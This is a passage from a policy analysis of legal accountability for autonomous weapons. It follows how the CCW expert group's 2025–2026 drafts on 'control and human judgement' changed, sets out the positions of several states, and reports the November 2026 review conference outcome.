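The judgment shows that a state can be answerable for a mistaken strike even if no individual meant to kill civilians. But it came eleven years after the attack, against a state that had by then left the Council of Europe and was ignoring the court. State responsibility also requires a breach, so it does not help the families in the third version of the bus case.

National law can also punish certain negligent violations, as crimes in some states and through disciplinary or administrative penalties in others. Lawful combatants have immunity from ordinary criminal law only for acts that comply with IHL. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder over the downing of Flight 17 because they were not entitled to this immunity, even though the court thought the airliner had probably been mistaken for a military aircraft. Negligence is harder to prove against the user of an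 autonomous weapon, because an operator who saw only a high-confidence match on a screen may not have been careless, though the screen's designer may have been. Civil claims face further obstacles. American law, for example, largely protects the armed forces and their contractors from suits over combat.

The duty to investigate violations is probably more useful. A 2023 post by SIPRI researchers on the ICRC's blog emphasises that states are obliged to prevent and suppress violations, and that discussions of autonomous weapons have dealt with this obligation only superficially. States must search for people suspected of grave breaches and bring them before a court, whatever their nationality. Autonomous weapons can make an investigation harder if nobody can explain what the software did, but SIPRI notes that digital logs could make it easier. If a munition transmitted its images, settings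 and software version before impact, those records would be better evidence than a frightened gunner's memory. States would have to require such records when they order the weapon, and keep them where the unit under investigation can't delete them.

States could also create new offences, such as recklessly launching an autonomous weapon. A person would commit this offence if they launched the weapon knowing that they lacked the information needed to judge the attack, or ignoring a restriction in the manual. Because the offence would concern the decision at launch, a prosecutor wouldn't have to explain the machine's behaviour or prove that the accused expected the bus to be hit. It would punish the commander in the first version and nobody in the other two, which seems right. The main objection is that an officer who takes the same risk with artillery would face a lesser charge or none. States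 could answer this by extending the offence to all weapons, but many armed forces would resist that.

In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof argues that states should pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not their acts were lawful. The families in all three versions of the bus case would receive compensation without anyone being found guilty, and a state that used unreliable weapons would pay more often. A rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war, so they could not replace punishment for a commander who ignored a known defect.

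## What governments have agreed about human judgement and control

Governments agree most readily that people remain responsible, whatever a machine does. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one state can block a text. A text they all accept is good evidence of the minimum they agree on, but they may interpret its wording differently.

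### How the wording changed

In 2019 the member states adopted eleven guiding principles. One requires humans to retain responsibility for decisions about using weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. Another calls for "human-machine interaction" to ensure that the use of a weapon complies with international law, but allows this interaction to take different forms at different stages of the weapon's life. This rules out very little, since even an engineer who sets the matching threshold of a radar-seeking munition years before a war is interacting with the machine.

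In 2023 the member states gave their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) the harder task of agreeing on the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. His draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), went well beyond the guiding principles. Under its main provision, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States "should ensure" this through measures that include limits on targets, area, duration and the number of engagements.

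UNODA (2026), the United Nations' disarmament office, lists another rolling text of 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July and a revised draft of 3 September. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it to the member states the following week, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He told them that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them.

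"Human judgement and control" had by then become "control and human judgment", a change that delegates argued over at length in the experts' last session. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also an automatic transcript, Israel welcomed the new order because people could easily read the old phrase to mean ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it could suggest a machine controlling itself. The chair's compromise was to add that human beings exercise this control "directly or indirectly".

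The United States had opposed the combined phrase a year earlier. It argued that states interpret such terms differently and that treating them as a single standard leaves more room for differing interpretations, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* from Reaching Critical Will, a campaign group that monitors the talks. Instead, it wanted the experts to spell out what existing law requires.

Even delegations that wanted stronger wording did not ask for a person to steer the weapon throughout. Norway and Pakistan both accepted that the law doesn't require constant direct control. The ICRC told the meeting that people must control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but need not directly control the weapon itself. These statements are strong evidence that states do not currently share Lieblich's reading of the law, which requires a human to exercise discretion until the moment of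 the strike. They are compatible with the ICRC's view that people may make legal judgements before activating the weapon, within strict limits.

The experts also agreed on a definition after years of trying. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair put his understanding of it on record a few hours before they adopted the report. In his reading, the definition covers any weapon with the relevant capability, whatever its designers intended, including one that picks its targets from within a class, such as enemy radars. He distinguished such a class from a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. Harpy therefore fits the definition, while the hypothetical munition that attacks one of twelve tanks in a known depot probably doesn't.

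This is close to the distinction Moyes tried to draw between a known group of vehicles and vehicles scattered over a wide area. But the states used theirs to decide which weapons the text covers, and it doesn't settle whether a commander may judge a whole class of targets in advance.

### Whether a human must make the assessment or answer for it

The December draft called for states to operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command, which included "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a human must personally conclude that the expected strikes are lawful. It could also mean that a human must answer for the assessment by ensuring that an adequate one takes place, while software does part of the work.

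Suppose a munition estimates how many people are near a radar and strikes if the number is below a limit. If a human only has to answer for the assessment, it may be enough that the commander had good reason to trust the software and its settings. If a human has to make the assessment, the commander must also have judged that no strike the munition might carry out would cause excessive harm.

The words "by a human" favour the stricter interpretation. But the clause continues "in particular with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions", so the human must assess what those functions may cause, not necessarily each target. A commander could do that before launch. The clause had probably become weaker by the summer. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to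 the last session, summarises it as ensuring that a human "can assess" compliance, but someone who can assess an attack might not do so.

The chair then proposed more explicit wording. People could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of the attack that using the weapon would comply with IHL. As a result, delegations had to say what they thought the law required.

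Israel objected most clearly, telling the United Nations meeting that IHL does not require human determination and that the text should address the lawful outcome rather than the decision-making process. It proposed replacing the clause with "provided that the use of laws will comply with applicable IHL". In its view, people may exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its settings, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Israel's position is the closest to Sari's because it would leave open who or what completes each part of the assessment.

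Nigeria supported the requirement that humans determine whether an attack is lawful. Bangladesh wanted to strengthen it by requiring people to consider the circumstances of the attack, not just make a general legal assessment. Norway agreed that humans must interpret the law and apply it to the facts, but thought the chair's wording implied that a determination before activation would always be enough. Norway pointed to the duty of constant care, which requires people to reassess when circumstances change.

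Pakistan took this objection further, arguing that if the text makes control conditional on a determination, a state could claim to have met the requirement by predicting in good faith that a weapon will behave lawfully, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished between acting with care, which a commander can do at launch, and having the capacity to act, which depends on the weapon.

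An Irish proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway still built on the Irish text, adding that the capacity must extend to cases where changed circumstances call for a reassessment. It told Singapore that this did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon when the law requires one.

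Norway's wording works well for a ship's gun, because nothing requires a new judgement between one incoming missile and the next, and the crew can still switch the gun off. It suits Harpy less well. If medics set up a first-aid post beside a radar while the munition is searching, the law requires a new judgement, but the crew may have no way to send it. Norway's wording would therefore limit such munitions to places where such a change is very unlikely.

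Britain and Canada took positions in between. Both want a human to judge but do not want to specify when. Britain argued that Article 57 requires judgements about expected harm and advantage, and that armed forces carry out those judgements through "measures of control", some applied to people and others to the weapon. It warned against concentrating on responsibility at a single point in the weapon's life. Canada wanted to keep a clause on the human role, but described that role as determining which actions, before or during the attack, are needed to keep the effects lawful.

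Israel and Norway are both member states and neither blocked the report, so each can evidently reconcile the final wording with its own view of the law. Türkiye put on record that it joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. It also took every "must" in the text to restate existing obligations, which for Türkiye do not include those of Additional Protocol I because it has not joined that treaty.

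### What national policies require

The United States has the most detailed public policy. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If they cannot, they must stop or seek further instructions. Senior officials must approve most new types before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

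The directive does not define "appropriate" or require anyone to assess each target, so it fits the view that people judge in advance and the weapon carries out their judgements. In September 2026 the United States praised the experts' paragraphs on control and human judgement as "critical advances in our collective thinking", which suggests it did not think they demanded more than its own policy.

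A 2022 British policy paper calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Russia told the member states that human control is an important element in complying with international humanitarian law, but that each state should decide on its forms and methods. Under that position, a government can endorse "human control" and decide for itself what satisfies it. Russia also saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

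China has long been willing to consider a narrow ban. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features. Two of these features are that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that the weapon can learn to do more than people expected. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover hardly any existing weapons. China welcomed the experts' report and said it supports developing further rules by consensus.

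A larger group of states wants a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 in September. Of these, 70 are parties to the convention, a majority of its 128. Austria, a leading member of the group, holds that humans must always remain in control. Panama argued that distinction, proportionality and precautions require a great deal of human reasoning. A state can want a treaty without wanting a person to approve every strike. Switzerland also seeks binding rules but, according to the ICRC, agrees that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon.

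### What dropped out of the text

Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Several of the changes concern conditions that make a judgement made before an attack more reliable.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
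|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Restrict use to "military objects", which the ICRC reads as military objectives by nature | Missing from the July draft; the ICRC asked for it back |
| Number of engagements | Named among the limits on an operation | Missing from the chair's proposal in the last session; Norway, Nigeria and others asked for it back |
| Changes by the weapon to its own mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Still under discussion on the last day; afterwards France counted limits on such changes among the missing elements |
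| Review of modified weapons | Review any modification with a significant impact on targeting or effects | France and the United States both left it for future work |
| Making, acquiring or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Deleted by the chair on 3 September |

In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair explained the last deletion. Some delegates rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He preferred to leave the subject to future negotiations.

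The number of engagements matters more for human judgement. Norway described a cap on engagements as a practical way to keep a weapon's behaviour in line with what people decided before activation, because the weapon would need new authorisation once it reached the cap. The broader phrase "scale of operation" may include such a cap, but a commander can comply with it by limiting the area alone, and one judgement at launch could then cover any number of strikes.

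Limits on what a weapon may change by itself are even more important, because the commander has not assessed a target profile that the software widens afterwards. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL, since some lawful updates may take place within limits people set beforehand. That exception is reasonable for a change of route, but somebody would still have to establish that a new target profile is lawful, and there may be nobody to do so during the mission.

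The July draft also required that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In his redraft of 3 September, the chair kept the terms but added an explanation, because some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of IHL. His summary of the adopted report omits all four and refers instead to a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

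Keeping only that requirement would make a considerable difference. A commander may understand that a munition behaves erratically near power lines and still be unable to say what it will strike there. A judgement made before an attack needs predictability because it rests entirely on a forecast. Traceability and explainability are mainly useful afterwards, when investigators want to know why the munition hit a bus and whether the next one will do the same.

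Strictly requiring explainability would also have excluded some weapons that otherwise perform well, such as those that recognise targets by learned features. Omitting a predictability requirement matters less, because the July draft separately prohibited using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Applying that prohibition seriously means assessing how predictable the weapon is.

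### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' report was not binding, and their mandate ended with it. At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, the member states had to decide what should follow. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which relays Associated Press reporting. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a resolution that called for negotiations.

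They did not get that mandate when the talks ended early on 21 November, after running through the night. Anews reports that the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the participants settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* takes this explanation from the Swiss broadcaster RTS, which also reported that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

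*Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua that draws on The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits by dragging out the UN talks, while the United States did not support binding rules. It also reports that more than 100 states wanted a treaty. Stop Killer Robots complained that campaigners and observers were shut out of many of the discussions, which would make it hard for outsiders to check who argued what.

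Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". The secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and she stressed that one was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both judgements have some basis. The experts previously had to list possible elements of an instrument, and now they have to develop the instrument itself. But Austria had warned in September that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues, and the result is closer to the request from India and the United States for more time for expert work.

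The wording of an agreement matters more than its legal form in determining who must assess an attack. A binding protocol that required control and human judgement, exercised "directly or indirectly", would let Israel and Norway keep interpreting that requirement as they do now. A non-binding text could have more practical effect if it stated that a person must judge the expected harm before activation and be able to act on a new judgement later, because armed forces could write that into their manuals and their specifications for new weapons. The next two years of talks will therefore matter most if the experts return to the clause on what humans must determine.

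States that want a clear answer could also negotiate outside the convention, which requires consensus. Stop Killer Robots has pointed to the General Assembly, where a majority could start negotiations. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the convention, and both are stricter than anything its members had agreed. South Africa wants a treaty but warned against moving the talks out of the convention, because it brings together states with very different security interests. A treaty among willing states could explicitly require a human to make the assessment, but Russia, Israel and the United States would probably not join it.
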